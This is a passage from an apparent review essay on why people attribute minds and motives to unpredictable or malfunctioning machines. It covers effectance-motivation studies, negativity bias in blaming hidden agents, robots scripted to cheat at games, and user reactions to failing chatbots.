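In Study 3, 23 people learned which of 32 gadgets were predictable and had to get a perfect score on a quiz about this. They then lay in a brain scanner and rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own. On a scale from 1 to 5, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.73 and the predictable ones 1.58, a much larger difference than in Study 2. This may be partly because participants had just memorised which gadgets were unpredictable and then saw the two kinds in separate blocks with different background colours, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected.

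The scans were meant to show whether people giving these ratings were thinking about minds, seeing something move like a living creature, or noticing that something was unpredictable. Thinking about other people's minds usually involves the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, while the other two involve different regions. When participants rated the unpredictable gadgets, activity rose in a lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex and an adjoining area, but not in the regions the researchers had linked to the other two explanations. This activity also rose and fell with activity in a wider network that people use when thinking about minds.

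Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that the ratings "may not be mere metaphor", but brain activity can't settle whether such ratings express belief. The researchers acknowledge that the same region is active when people process rewards or notice that a prediction was wrong. The participants were also answering a question about minds throughout, so the scans provide some evidence of how people judge a gadget's mind when asked, but not of whether they would have thought of a mind unprompted.

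### A robot that answers yes or no

Study 4 most closely resembles a conversation with a chatbot. Fifty-five visitors to a science museum in Chicago each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers had nothing to do with the questions. One group got five yeses and five noes in random order, a second got eight yeses and two noes, and a third got two yeses and eight noes.

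On a 5-point scale, the group that got an even mix of yes and no answers gave Asimo an average of 1.87 for humanlike mental states, compared with 1.57 in the mostly-yes group and 1.26 in the mostly-no group. As the researchers had predicted, the even mix produced more anthropomorphism than the other two conditions did on average. But the difference from the mostly-yes group alone was not statistically significant, so the result depends largely on the low ratings from the mostly-no group. Visitors also rated the mostly-no robot as the most predictable, perhaps because "no" happened to be the right answer to more of their questions.

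If the result carries over to chatbots, sampling settings could affect how much a chatbot seems to have a mind, even when nothing goes wrong. A chatbot that always picks the most probable token should give the same answer each time it gets the same question. One with a higher temperature varies its wording and sometimes the opinion it gives, so it should seem slightly more like something with a mind.

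One finding from Study 4 fits the theory less well. The theory treats understanding and prediction as parts of one desire, but visitors' ratings of how well they understood Asimo's thought process had almost no correlation with how predictable they found the robot (.038). The understanding ratings also hardly differed between the groups. Waytz and colleagues suggest that visitors may have misread the question, or that understanding and prediction are distinct in such a setting.

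### Reasons to predict

In the earlier studies, the researchers made the gadget or robot less predictable. In Study 5, they kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed how much people had to gain from predicting it. Sixty-three people watched six videos of a robot that each stopped before the end. In one, a person hit the robot, and the screen showed two possible outcomes, that the robot would strike back or that it would retract. Half of the participants had to predict what would happen in each video and earned a dollar for each correct answer. The others only read the two possible outcomes.

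On a 7-point scale, people who were predicting for money gave the robot an average of 2.20 for mental states, against 1.65 in the other group. Since both groups saw the same videos, an association between humans and unpredictability can't explain this difference, which makes Study 5 the best evidence that motivation plays a part. But the other group had neither the task nor the payment, and having to decide whether a robot will hit back may lead people to think about what it wants, even if they have little interest in the answer. The predicting group also rated the robot slightly higher on traits such as usefulness and strength. That difference wasn't significant, but the effect on mental states wasn't significantly larger, so the study doesn't show that the effect was specific to mental states.

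All these averages are low. The table below puts the ratings from Studies 2 to 5 on a common scale, where 0% means "not at all" and 100% is the highest possible rating.

| Study | People | Comparison condition | Unpredictable or motivated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: gadget descriptions | 32 | 12% | 17% |
| 3: gadgets in the scanner | 23 | 15% | 43% |
| 4: Asimo's answers | 55 | 14% (mostly yes), 7% (mostly no) | 22% |
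| 5: predicting for money | 63 | 11% | 20% |

Even the unpredictable gadgets and robots got ratings in the lower half of the scale, and four of the 23 people in the scanner answered "not at all" for every gadget. The experiments therefore show that unpredictability makes people somewhat less sure that a machine has no mind, but not that it makes them think the machine has one. The samples were also small, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

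### What anthropomorphism does for the user

If people anthropomorphize things to feel that they understand and can predict them, doing so should give them that feeling. Study 6 tested this with 42 people, who watched short videos of a puppy, an expressive robot called Kismet, Clocky, and moving shapes like those in Heider and Simmel's film. Each person described two of the four as though they were human and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They then rated how well they understood each one and how well they could predict what it would do next.

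On average, people rated the things they had anthropomorphized 0.13 standard deviations above the mean, and the things they had described objectively 0.13 below it. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of it may come from the objective instructions, since there was no condition in which people wrote however they liked. Someone who has to describe a puppy without mentioning what it wants may feel that they understand it less than usual.

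The researchers also measured only how well people thought they could predict behaviour, not how accurate their predictions were. Thinking about what a puppy wants probably does help people predict what it will do. With a chatbot stuck in a loop, the same approach may give the user as much confidence but a wrong prediction. A customer who decides that the chatbot is stalling has an explanation and a plan, and probably feels more in control. That feeling may help explain why people hold on to such explanations even when they don't work.

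### Later tests with robots

Robot researchers soon tested the theory with people who expected to deal with the machine themselves. Older studies of how people judge one another had suggested that this expectation would matter. Participants who expected to meet someone were more likely to explain that person's behaviour by their character, presumably because they would soon need to predict it. Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, varied whether people expected to interact with a robot and whether its behaviour was predictable. As the theory predicts, people anthropomorphised the unpredictable robot more when they expected to interact with it. They were also more accepting of it, whereas people in Study 2 had found unpredictable gadgets less appealing. This may be because people want an alarm clock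 to do one job reliably but enjoy some surprises from a robot they expect to talk to.

A later experiment found no such effect. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, tested two opposing predictions. A robot might seem more human when it moves in time with a person, because it resembles that person, or when it moves differently, because it is unpredictable and so appears to act on its own. The researchers recruited 54 people and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. In one session, each participant and a robot turned their heads in synchrony, and in another they avoided matching each other. The robot led the movements for half of the participants, and the other half led the robot.

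The researchers then measured anthropomorphism in several ways. Participants filled in questionnaires about the robot's mind, divided some money between themselves and the robot, and shared a reaction-time task with it that measured how similar to themselves they took it to be. Synchrony made no difference to any of these measures. People who anthropomorphized the robot more did offer it more money, which suggests that the measures captured something real.

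Heijnen and colleagues concluded that either their design was poor or synchrony doesn't affect anthropomorphism. The result is weaker evidence against the effectance theory than it may seem. If resemblance and unpredictability both increase anthropomorphism, their effects could have cancelled out. When participants led, the researchers also told them in advance that the robot would either copy or avoid copying them. They couldn't predict each movement of a robot that avoided copying them, but they already knew why it moved that way, so they had less to explain. Users of malfunctioning chatbots usually have no such explanation.

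### Applying the theory to a repetition loop

A repetition loop is a difficult case for the theory because it is surprising at first but quickly becomes predictable. "Let me look into that for you" seems odd the second time and odder the third, but by the tenth the customer can predict the next line as well as the engineer can.

If unpredictability makes people see a mind, the impression should be strongest in the first few copies and then fade. Waytz and colleagues report several things that support this. The Asimo that mostly answered no was the most predictable of the three and got the lowest ratings for mental states. They also quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who suggested in 1950 that unfamiliar things arouse this motivation and that it disappears as they become familiar. They note that people may see even a human who behaves in a rote, predictable way as a "mindless" automaton.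 On this view, forty identical lines should make the chatbot look like a broken machine.

But effectance motivation also includes the desire for control and understanding, and the loop still frustrates both. The customer knows what the chatbot will print next, but not why, and nothing they type gets them an answer. If the impression of a mind depends on lack of control, it could last as long as the loop does, or even grow with each failed attempt to stop it. The customer would then be likely to choose a motive that makes a person both predictable and hard to influence, such as stubbornness or stalling. The theory doesn't predict which motive people will choose, only that they become more likely to look for one.

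Study 2 can't show which of these predictions is right, because its unpredictable gadgets were also the ones people couldn't control. "Unpredictable" also has two meanings in this research. Asimo's mixed answers were unpredictable because nobody could guess the next one, while the students' computers in Study 1 were unpredictable because they didn't do what computers are supposed to do. A computer that crashes every afternoon is unpredictable only in the second sense, and so is a chatbot's loop after the first few repetitions. Study 1 suggests that failures of this second kind are associated with seeing a mind in the machine, but it can't show that the failures cause it.

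An experiment could test whether predictability or control matters more by showing everyone the same chatbot stuck in a loop and asking them to rate how much of a mind it seems to have after the third, tenth and fortieth copies. Half of the participants would have a button that stops the loop. If predictability matters most, ratings should fall in both groups as the copies accumulate. If control matters most, ratings should stay higher among people without the button.

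Experience with earlier loops should also matter. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) suggest that people may attribute more to humanlike robots when the robots are new to them, and less as they learn how they work. They also expect people to keep revising their first impressions as they watch what a robot does. Someone who has seen several loops and learned that a new conversation ends them can both predict and control the next one. On either version of the theory, that person should have less need to explain it by a motive.

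The other two failures differ from loops in how surprising they are. In role bleed, the chatbot writes the user's turn, so the user loses both predictability and control, and each invented message can be a new surprise. Persona drift may be too gradual to surprise anyone. The theory would then predict a stronger reaction when a company replaces the model overnight and the personality changes suddenly.

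## Bad outcomes and the search for someone to blame

Malfunctions usually annoy or harm users as well as surprising them. Waytz and colleagues found that students with troublesome computers tended to see minds in the machines, but couldn't tell whether the surprise or the trouble was responsible. In other experiments, people looked for an agent behind a loss more readily than behind a win, even when the two were equally likely, which suggests that trouble has an effect of its own.

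### Losses and unseen agents

The psychologist Carey Morewedge reported four such experiments in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). Two used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Participants judged whether the partner making the offers was a human or a computer. They guessed human more often when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good.

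Guessing that a stingy partner is human makes some sense, since a person who makes a stingy offer keeps more of the money and a computer has no use for it. But in the second experiment, participants still took stingy partners for humans more often than generous ones, even though the human partners had no financial stake in the game.

In the other two experiments, participants gambled at explicitly equal odds of winning and losing. They were most likely to think another participant had influenced the gamble when they lost, although that participant was impartial. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, this was true whether they had expected to win or lose, which makes unpredictability an unlikely explanation.

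The tendency may start early. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) found that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one. Control experiments suggested that the infants were responding to the outcome itself, not to differences in how the claw looked or moved.

Morewedge suggests that people find it more satisfying to blame somebody's intentions than to blame chance or themselves. He gives the example of someone who loses an important file and believes the computer is "out to get them", though nobody credits the computer when files are easy to find. But the experiments don't test this example. In the ultimatum game, the computer was the mindless alternative to a human partner, and a bad offer made people less likely to think they were playing with a computer. The closest equivalent for a chatbot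 user might be to suspect that a person, perhaps someone at the company, is behind the failure.

### When blaming an agent is reasonable

Suppose someone interferes with one round of a game in ten. A player loses 90% of the rounds with interference and 50% of the rest. In 1,000 rounds, the 100 with interference include 90 losses and 10 wins, and the other 900 include 450 of each. Interference therefore occurs in 90 of the 540 losses, or about 17%, and in 10 of the 460 wins, or about 2%. A player who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of interference in a round should raise that estimate after a loss and lower it after a win. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

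This result assumes that interference usually causes losses. If the person interfering caused wins and losses equally often, the suspicion should stay at 10% after a win or a loss. The other participant in Morewedge's gambles was impartial, so by this standard the people who blamed losses on that participant were wrong. They may have assumed, as is usually true in ordinary life, that someone who tampers with a gamble does it for their own gain.

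In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (2019), Hayley Dorfman and colleagues tested whether people adjust to what they know about a hidden agent, using two experiments with 80 and 255 participants. *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), by Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, describes the task in detail. Participants imagine mining for gold in the Wild West and repeatedly choose between two mines, one of which yields gold more often. In some territories, a bandit sometimes steals the gold and leaves rocks. In others, a tycoon sometimes leaves extra gold. Participants know which of the two is around, but they never see either one act.

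In the 2021 version, the agent intervened in 30% of the rounds. In the other rounds, the better mine paid off 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. If a player in bandit territory gets rocks from the better mine, the chance that the bandit put them there is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 59%. For the worse mine, which often fails anyway, it is only about 38%. A sensible player should therefore learn less about a mine from a loss in bandit territory, because the bandit may have caused it. For the same reason, the player should learn less from a win in tycoon territory.

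People in the 2019 experiments did both. They discounted good outcomes when they knew that a hidden agent tended to cause them, so the asymmetry depended on their beliefs about the agent and not just on how unpleasant a loss is. This suggests a more charitable reading of Morewedge's results, in which people blame agents for losses because they expect hidden agents to be hostile. But the two sets of experiments measured different things, since Dorfman and colleagues mainly studied how much people learned about the mines.

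People can also blame an agent without acting on that belief. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning strengthens with age* describes a version of the task for different age groups, in which children attributed outcomes to hidden agents more often than adolescents and adults did. But according to *The hidden agent of decision making*, a summary of the research, a simple learning model that ignored the agents best fitted the children's choices. A user who accuses a chatbot of sabotage and then calmly refreshes the page may be doing the same.

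### Why the inference fails for software

Bayes' rule applies to any hidden cause, whether or not it has a mind. If a leaky cart lost the gold on 30% of trips, every number in the bandit calculation would be the same. A loss can therefore be good evidence that something is interfering without being evidence of an agent. The miners could infer an agent because the researchers had told them about the bandit. When the phone company's chatbot gets stuck, the customer has good evidence that something is wrong, but the hidden cause could be either a repetition loop or a wish to keep subscribers.

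In the example of the mines, rocks from the better mine were stronger evidence of the bandit, because that mine seldom failed on its own. A good reputation can have the same effect with software. Someone who believes that software does exactly what its makers want will find a motive more plausible after a failure than someone who sees it get stuck in loops every week.

Repeated failures can mislead people even more. Suppose the customer starts with a 10% suspicion that the chatbot is working against them throughout the conversation, and treats each repeated line as a separate loss with the probabilities given above. Each loss multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After ten lines, the odds have risen from 1 to 9 to about 40 to 1, or a probability of nearly 98%. That would be correct if the lines were independent, but in a loop each copy makes the next one more likely. The ten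 lines are therefore closer to a single piece of evidence, and counting them as one loss raises the suspicion only to about 17%.

Users may also overlook the successes. On the same figures, a good answer divides the odds by five, enough to offset nearly three failures. A customer who has had twenty useful replies this year and one loop should be less suspicious than before they first used the chatbot. But if Morewedge is right that people seldom look for an agent when things go well, those twenty replies may barely reduce the customer's suspicion.

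### Robots that cheat

In 2010, Short, Hart and colleagues at Yale had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. Nico played fairly with one group. With a second group, it announced in three rounds that it had won when it had lost or tied. With a third, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture. Justin Hart reports in the course slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that participants took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed hand for cheating. They also attributed more agency to the robot when it changed its hand.

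Either move would have given the robot a win, so who benefited can't explain this difference. A false announcement is easy to explain as a fault in reading one of the hands. It is harder to imagine a fault that moves the robot's fingers into exactly the gesture that beats the opponent's.

A later experiment by Litoiu and colleagues (2015) did vary who benefited. As Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, a robot cheated to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. Participants were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. Cheating to lose also breaks the rules, but people apparently took it less as a sign of a mind.

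The Yale team thinks people have a specialised detector for cheating. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team writes that the impression of agency persisted after the cheating ended, even when participants later saw evidence against it. Negativity bias is another possible explanation, because cheating to win was the only kind that made the participant lose.

Yasuda and colleagues tested a third explanation, that any breach of social norms suggests a mind. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds. The first two times the robot lost in the middle rounds, it cheated in one group, swore in another, insulted the participant in a third and stretched its hand in the control group. Participants in the cheating group spoke 35% of all their words during those two rounds, compared with 15% in the insult group, 10% in the swearing group and 7% in the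 control group.

People can talk to a robot without attributing a motive to it, but after the game the researchers also asked them to describe the robot's behaviour. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from looked for answers that attributed beliefs, intentions or desires to the robot, such as "The robot rigged the game in his own favor." These were significantly more common after cheating than in the control group. Yasuda and colleagues conclude that only cheating produces a lasting impression of agency, but the difference between cheating and the other two breaches wasn't significant in these answers. The experiment also couldn't distinguish a cheating detector from a negativity bias, since neither swearing nor insults changed who won.

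People can also read a motive into an ordinary mistake when they lose something by it. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie gave 40 students a false count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt, costing them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% said it was at least somewhat morally accountable. A wrong count could easily be a mistake, so the students who accused Robovie of lying went beyond what they had seen, although the researchers had arranged the false count.

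*Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) describes an experiment with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One dealt cards on a screen and competed with the participant, while the other advised the participant where to find the ace. For some of the 48 people recruited, the advice was right for nine rounds and wrong in the tenth, when they lost all their winnings. The two robots then turned to each other and made the gesture they used for celebrating a win. These participants came to see the adviser more negatively, and their attitude to robots in general also worsened, at least for a time. But without that gesture, a single wrong tip might have looked like a mistake.

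### Intentions and side effects

Moral disapproval can make an act seem more intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme while saying that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally when the programme was beneficial. This difference is known as the side-effect effect.

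In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of the board game Battleship in which a player either followed the rules or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Of the 179 people whose answers they analysed, about half saw a human player and the others saw a robot. On a 7-point scale, cheating raised the human's rating for intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. The overall increase was significant, but the difference between human and robot was not.

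The resemblance to Knobe's result is loose. The player moved the ship in order to win, not as a side effect, so people had good reason to call the move intentional whether or not they disapproved. Ullman and colleagues also suspect the question may have confused people. Cheating slightly raised the robot's rating for intelligence and lowered the human's, perhaps because people don't expect a robot to think of cheating.

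However, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) found that adults and preschool children presume good intentions. If an action has both good and bad effects, people assume that the agent meant the good ones, unless they have evidence otherwise. The chairman's remark that he doesn't care may be enough to remove the presumption. Users should therefore give the benefit of the doubt to a chatbot that answers correctly but deletes a draft in the process. They can't do the same for one that only prints useless lines, because there is no good effect they could assume it intended.

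Once people start thinking about motives, they may expect the worst one. In the first experiment in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 people read stories about characters with several motives and expected the characters to act on the worst one. The characters were fictional people, so the finding may not apply to machines. If it does, it could help explain why the phone company's customer suspects stalling before considering confusion.

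### Offers that seem too generous

People can suspect a motive even when the outcome isn't bad. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, studied the hidden risks or ulterior motives, called phantom costs, that people imagine to explain an offer that is better than it should be. The 664 people in their analysis read about a robot or a human pointing out a free parking space. In half of the stories, the robot or human also offered $10 to anyone who parked there. Participants decided whether to park, explained in their own words why they thought the offer had been made, and rated how suspicious they found it.

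The extra money raised the average rating for phantom costs from 3.10 to 4.55 out of 7 and made people less likely to park. For the robots, it also led to more explanations that cited beliefs, desires or intentions and fewer that cited programming or a fault. Unlike ratings of anger or trust, these explanations are direct evidence of how people make sense of an odd offer from a machine. They also show that people can see motives in a machine without a bad outcome, because $10 makes the offer financially better.

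Lebrun and colleagues think that people explain a robot's behavior by its mental states when they might lose something. People might instead first wonder what the robot wants and then imagine the loss. Since participants knew only what was in the story, both could happen at once.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people were less suspicious of the agents they rated as more humanlike overall. The overall measure of anthropomorphism combined several qualities, and people were less suspicious of robots that seemed friendly or rational but more suspicious of creepy ones. The offer of $10 lowered the overall score from 4.16 to 3.80, although it increased mental explanations. People can evidently suspect a robot of having a hidden plan even when they find it less humanlike.

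Some participants imagined that somebody was controlling the robot, and their suspicion of that person rose almost exactly in step with their suspicion of the robot and its offer. A comparable case would be a chatbot that offers a free month, unprompted, to a customer who has asked to cancel. The cause might be a pricing error, but many customers would look for a catch and might well attribute it to the company.

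### Anger without a motive

The research on cheating and phantom costs recorded some of what people thought a robot wanted or intended. Studies of failing computers and chatbots more often measure blame, anger or dissatisfaction, which people can feel without seeing a motive in the machine. A driver can blame a crash on faulty brakes without thinking that the brakes wanted it. Many people in the survey that Waytz and colleagues cite had scolded or cursed their computers, but they may only have been venting frustration.

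People often take the credit for a success and blame a partner for a failure. In *Are Computers Scapegoats?*, Moon and Nass (1998) asked whether people do the same with a computer. Participants gave a computer more credit for success, and less blame for failure, when its personality resembled their own. This is evidence that people divide responsibility with a computer somewhat as they would with a person, but not that they think it failed on purpose.

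People can also blame the company behind a chatbot. *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, by Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, cites a 2023 finding by Pavone and colleagues that customers blame the company more than the chatbot, because they think the chatbot has less control over what happens.

Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues write in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (2023) that about 10% of users are aggressive towards chatbots and similar programs, for example by swearing at them when they make mistakes. In their first experiment, 175 people used either a humanlike or a less humanlike chatbot that worked properly, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 people, both chatbots made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors led to aggression, especially in impulsive people.

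Seeing the chatbot as humanlike directly increased people's frustration with the errors, but it also made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced frustration. Frustrated people were less likely to use highly offensive words to a more humanlike chatbot. They may have been following ordinary manners, which wouldn't require them to believe that it had feelings. The experiments measured frustration and aggression, so they can't show whether anyone thought the chatbot was failing deliberately.

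In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues studied how customers who were already angry responded to humanlike chatbots. In nearly 35,000 chats with a mobile phone company's chatbot, its humanlike appearance was associated with lower satisfaction among angry customers. An experiment with 201 people, some of whom the researchers had made angry, gave a similar result. In another experiment, with 419 angry participants, those whose problem the chatbot failed to solve thought worse of the company if the chatbot was more humanlike. When the chatbot solved the problem, its appearance made no difference.

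Crolic and colleagues attribute this to higher expectations. People expect more of a humanlike chatbot, so they are more disappointed when it fails, and an experiment with 192 people supported this account. In their last study, the researchers lowered customers' expectations before the chat, and angry customers then stopped giving the humanlike chatbot worse ratings. This is hard to explain if they were punishing it for bad intentions, since a warning about a chatbot's limited abilities gives no information about whether it means well. But the researchers measured satisfaction, opinions of the company and willingness to buy, so the evidence on motives is only indirect.

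Kuanr and colleagues found that appearance had the opposite effect in three experiments on failed restaurant reservations and doctors' appointments, with 296, 169 and 176 people. Customers were more inclined to avoid the brand after a failure by a less humanlike chatbot than after one by a humanlike chatbot, and least inclined after a failure by a human. The researchers attribute this to distress, arguing that customers feel less able to put things right when dealing with a machine. The customers' mood may explain why the studies disagree, because Crolic and colleagues found the harm from a humanlike appearance among people who were angry before the chat started.

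## How people choose between a motive and a cause

People can be angry with a chatbot without thinking that it failed on purpose, so their anger doesn't reliably show how they explain the failure. Researchers can learn more by collecting explanations in people's own words and classifying them, or by asking people how plausible they find each of several explanations.

### Classifying what people say about robots

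De Graaf and Malle (2019) classified people's explanations of what robots do in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. Such an analysis starts by separating reasons from causes. In Malle's scheme, as Thellman and de Graaf describe it, someone who gives a reason also chooses whether to cite a belief or a desire, and whether to mark it with a word such as "thinks" or "wants".

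Suppose the phone company's customer has to say why the chatbot printed the same line forty times. "Because it wants to keep me" cites a desire, and "because it thinks I'll give up" cites a belief. "Because I'll give up eventually" cites the same belief without a mental word like "thinks". It can't be a mechanical explanation, because the customer hasn't given up yet and a future event can't have caused the repetition. It makes sense only if the chatbot expects the customer to give up. A researcher who only counted words like "wants" and "thinks" would miss that belief.

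"Because I asked to cancel" is harder to classify. The customer may mean that the request set off the loop, or that the chatbot noticed the request and decided to stall. Malle's test sentence helps distinguish the two, since only a customer who suspects stalling would add "and that was its reason for choosing to".

Thellman and de Graaf cite de Graaf and Malle as evidence that people use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, but people may use them more readily for some machines than for others. A 2022 review of 155 studies by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. The pattern seemed to depend on whether the machine interacted socially. A chatbot is hard to place in this order because it is a computer program whose main activity is conversation.

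Some people attribute fairly elaborate thoughts to robots. In an experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video in which a human tried to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper looked away. Nineteen per cent said the robot acted as it did because it believed the human was deceiving it. Robots of this kind arguably have no beliefs about people's intentions. Viewers who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later task, perhaps because they thought it knew what it was doing. They may also have been less willing to accept such offers before they saw the video.

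### Burnt cakes and self-driving cars

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) asked 90 students to rate ready-made explanations of behaviour. The students looked at eight photographs of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was, and then how plausible seven types of cause were, on scales from 1 to 7.

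The average intentionality rating was almost the same for the human (4.14) and the robot (4.16), and the plausibility ratings were similar in about 80% of the comparisons. Most of the differences concerned goals and personality. The table shows the ratings for the two mishaps, which are the events in the study closest to a malfunction.

| Possible cause | Burnt cake, human | Burnt cake, robot | Broken glass, human | Broken glass, robot |
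|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious goal | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| An uncontrollable event | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Personality | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Students found it more plausible that the robot had burnt the cake or broken the glass in pursuit of a goal than that a human had. Even so, they rated a goal as the least plausible of the seven causes for both of the robot's mishaps. Most evidently took the mishaps for accidents but were a little less sure of this than with a human. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent than humans. Another possibility is that people know how humans come to drop things but see less room for accidents in a machine that follows its program.

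The study has some weaknesses. The students who judged the robot rated their own technical competence lower than the others (4.20 against 4.80), which could account for part of the difference. The results and discussion sections are also inconsistent about whether the robot's mishaps seemed more or less intentional than the human's, so the goal ratings are better evidence. Finally, a still photograph with a caption leaves much less to interpret than a machine in use.

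One of the captions read "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner". Students rated a goal almost as plausible for the robot's lie as for the human's (5.4 against 5.8), but they thought the robot had much less control over lying. Thellman and colleagues had no explanation for this. The students may have thought somebody had programmed the robot to lie, in which case the goal would partly be that person's.

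People also mention goals when they explain machines in their own words. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short driving scenes and asked them for several types of explanation of what one of the vehicles did, including explanations that cite a purpose, cite earlier events, or describe how things could have gone differently. Participants referred to mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to cite a purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and no other quality predicted their ratings as well.

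Gyevnar and colleagues point out that explaining behaviour by its purpose is often useful because a goal leads to the same result even when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. A malfunction often produces a different result when circumstances change. For example, a repetition loop should end once most of the repeated lines are removed. People who prefer explanations by purpose may therefore apply them to the behaviour such explanations suit least.

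The study can't show how often people would make this mistake, because it dealt with driving decisions rather than breakdowns, and the researchers asked for each type of explanation. But earlier research cited by Gyevnar and colleagues found that adults sometimes accept explanations based on purpose even for inanimate processes, for example when they are short of time. Someone trying to cancel a contract before the next bill is under similar time pressure.

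### Conversation and responsiveness

Much of the research on what makes robots seem human concerns their design. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) lists voices, legs, wheels and the number of cameras in a robot's head among the features that other researchers have studied. A chatbot may have none of these, but it answers in sentences that depend on what the user has just said.

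This responsiveness can matter even without language. In a 2007 experiment by Terada and colleagues, people saw a motorised wheelchair that either reacted to what was happening or repeated a fixed pattern of movement, then chose which of Dennett's three stances suited it best. They preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted, according to *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026).

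If the same is true of chatbots, people should see motives more often in failures that respond to the user than in failures that don't. After the first few repeats, a repetition loop resembles the wheelchair's fixed pattern, particularly if it continues when the user types something new. A chatbot that contradicts each of the user's objections is reacting every time, so it should seem more like an opponent, although it may be repeating a single error.

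### Mental states without rationality or belief

Someone who has thought of a motive still needs to connect it with the behaviour. In Dennett's intentional stance, they do this by assuming that the machine is rational. Datteri argues that people could attribute beliefs and desires to a machine without this assumption, and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery is running low.

Suppose two owners both think the robot wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most sensible given that wish and belief. The second relies on the rule that when the robot wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. But the second owner can add other rules, such as that the robot sometimes makes a complete turn and stops, without asking whether doing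 so is sensible.

When the robot turns away from the kitchen, an owner who assumes it is rational can keep that assumption by crediting the robot with another belief, perhaps that the dining room has a more powerful docking station. The phone company's customer does something similar in deciding that the chatbot never wanted to help. The other owner can conclude that the robot still wants to recharge but that a fault is stopping it from acting on that desire. A chatbot user who says "it wants to answer, but it's stuck" is reasoning in the same way, crediting the chatbot with a desire but explaining the failure by a fault.

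Like Dennett's chess player, an owner can also use these mental states to predict what a robot will do without believing that it has them. If a bin is blocking the docking station, for example, the owner will move it so that the robot can get where it "wants" to go.

Datteri thinks that ordinary people may well combine mental states with mechanical rules when they explain a robot's behavior, since they know robots are designed, but he leaves this question to experiments. Existing questionnaires aren't well suited to answering it. In the most advanced one he discusses, by Marchesi and colleagues, people look at 34 picture stories about a robot called iCub and choose between two descriptions of each, one with mental states and one without. Their choices indicate whether they attribute a mind to the robot, but not whether they expect it to act sensibly. Someone who thinks a machine wants to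 do one thing but is stuck doing another has no obvious answer to choose.

People can also see a system as rational without giving it a mind. They can predict what a thermostat will do from its purpose, without thinking that it wants a warm room. Similarly, someone might say that a chatbot flatters people because its training rewarded replies that people liked. They could then predict more flattery without assuming that the chatbot wants to please.

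### When no other explanation is available

People may settle on a motive because they have no better way to predict what a machine will do. Thellman and colleagues argue that the behaviour of complex robots is often difficult or impossible to predict from their design. People then have little to rely on except what the robot seems to want and know.

A chatbot gives its users few ways to look for a cause. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain a heart specialist should see the same day. At first the clinic uses a simple score:

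score = 1.0 (abnormal heart trace) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause outside the heart)

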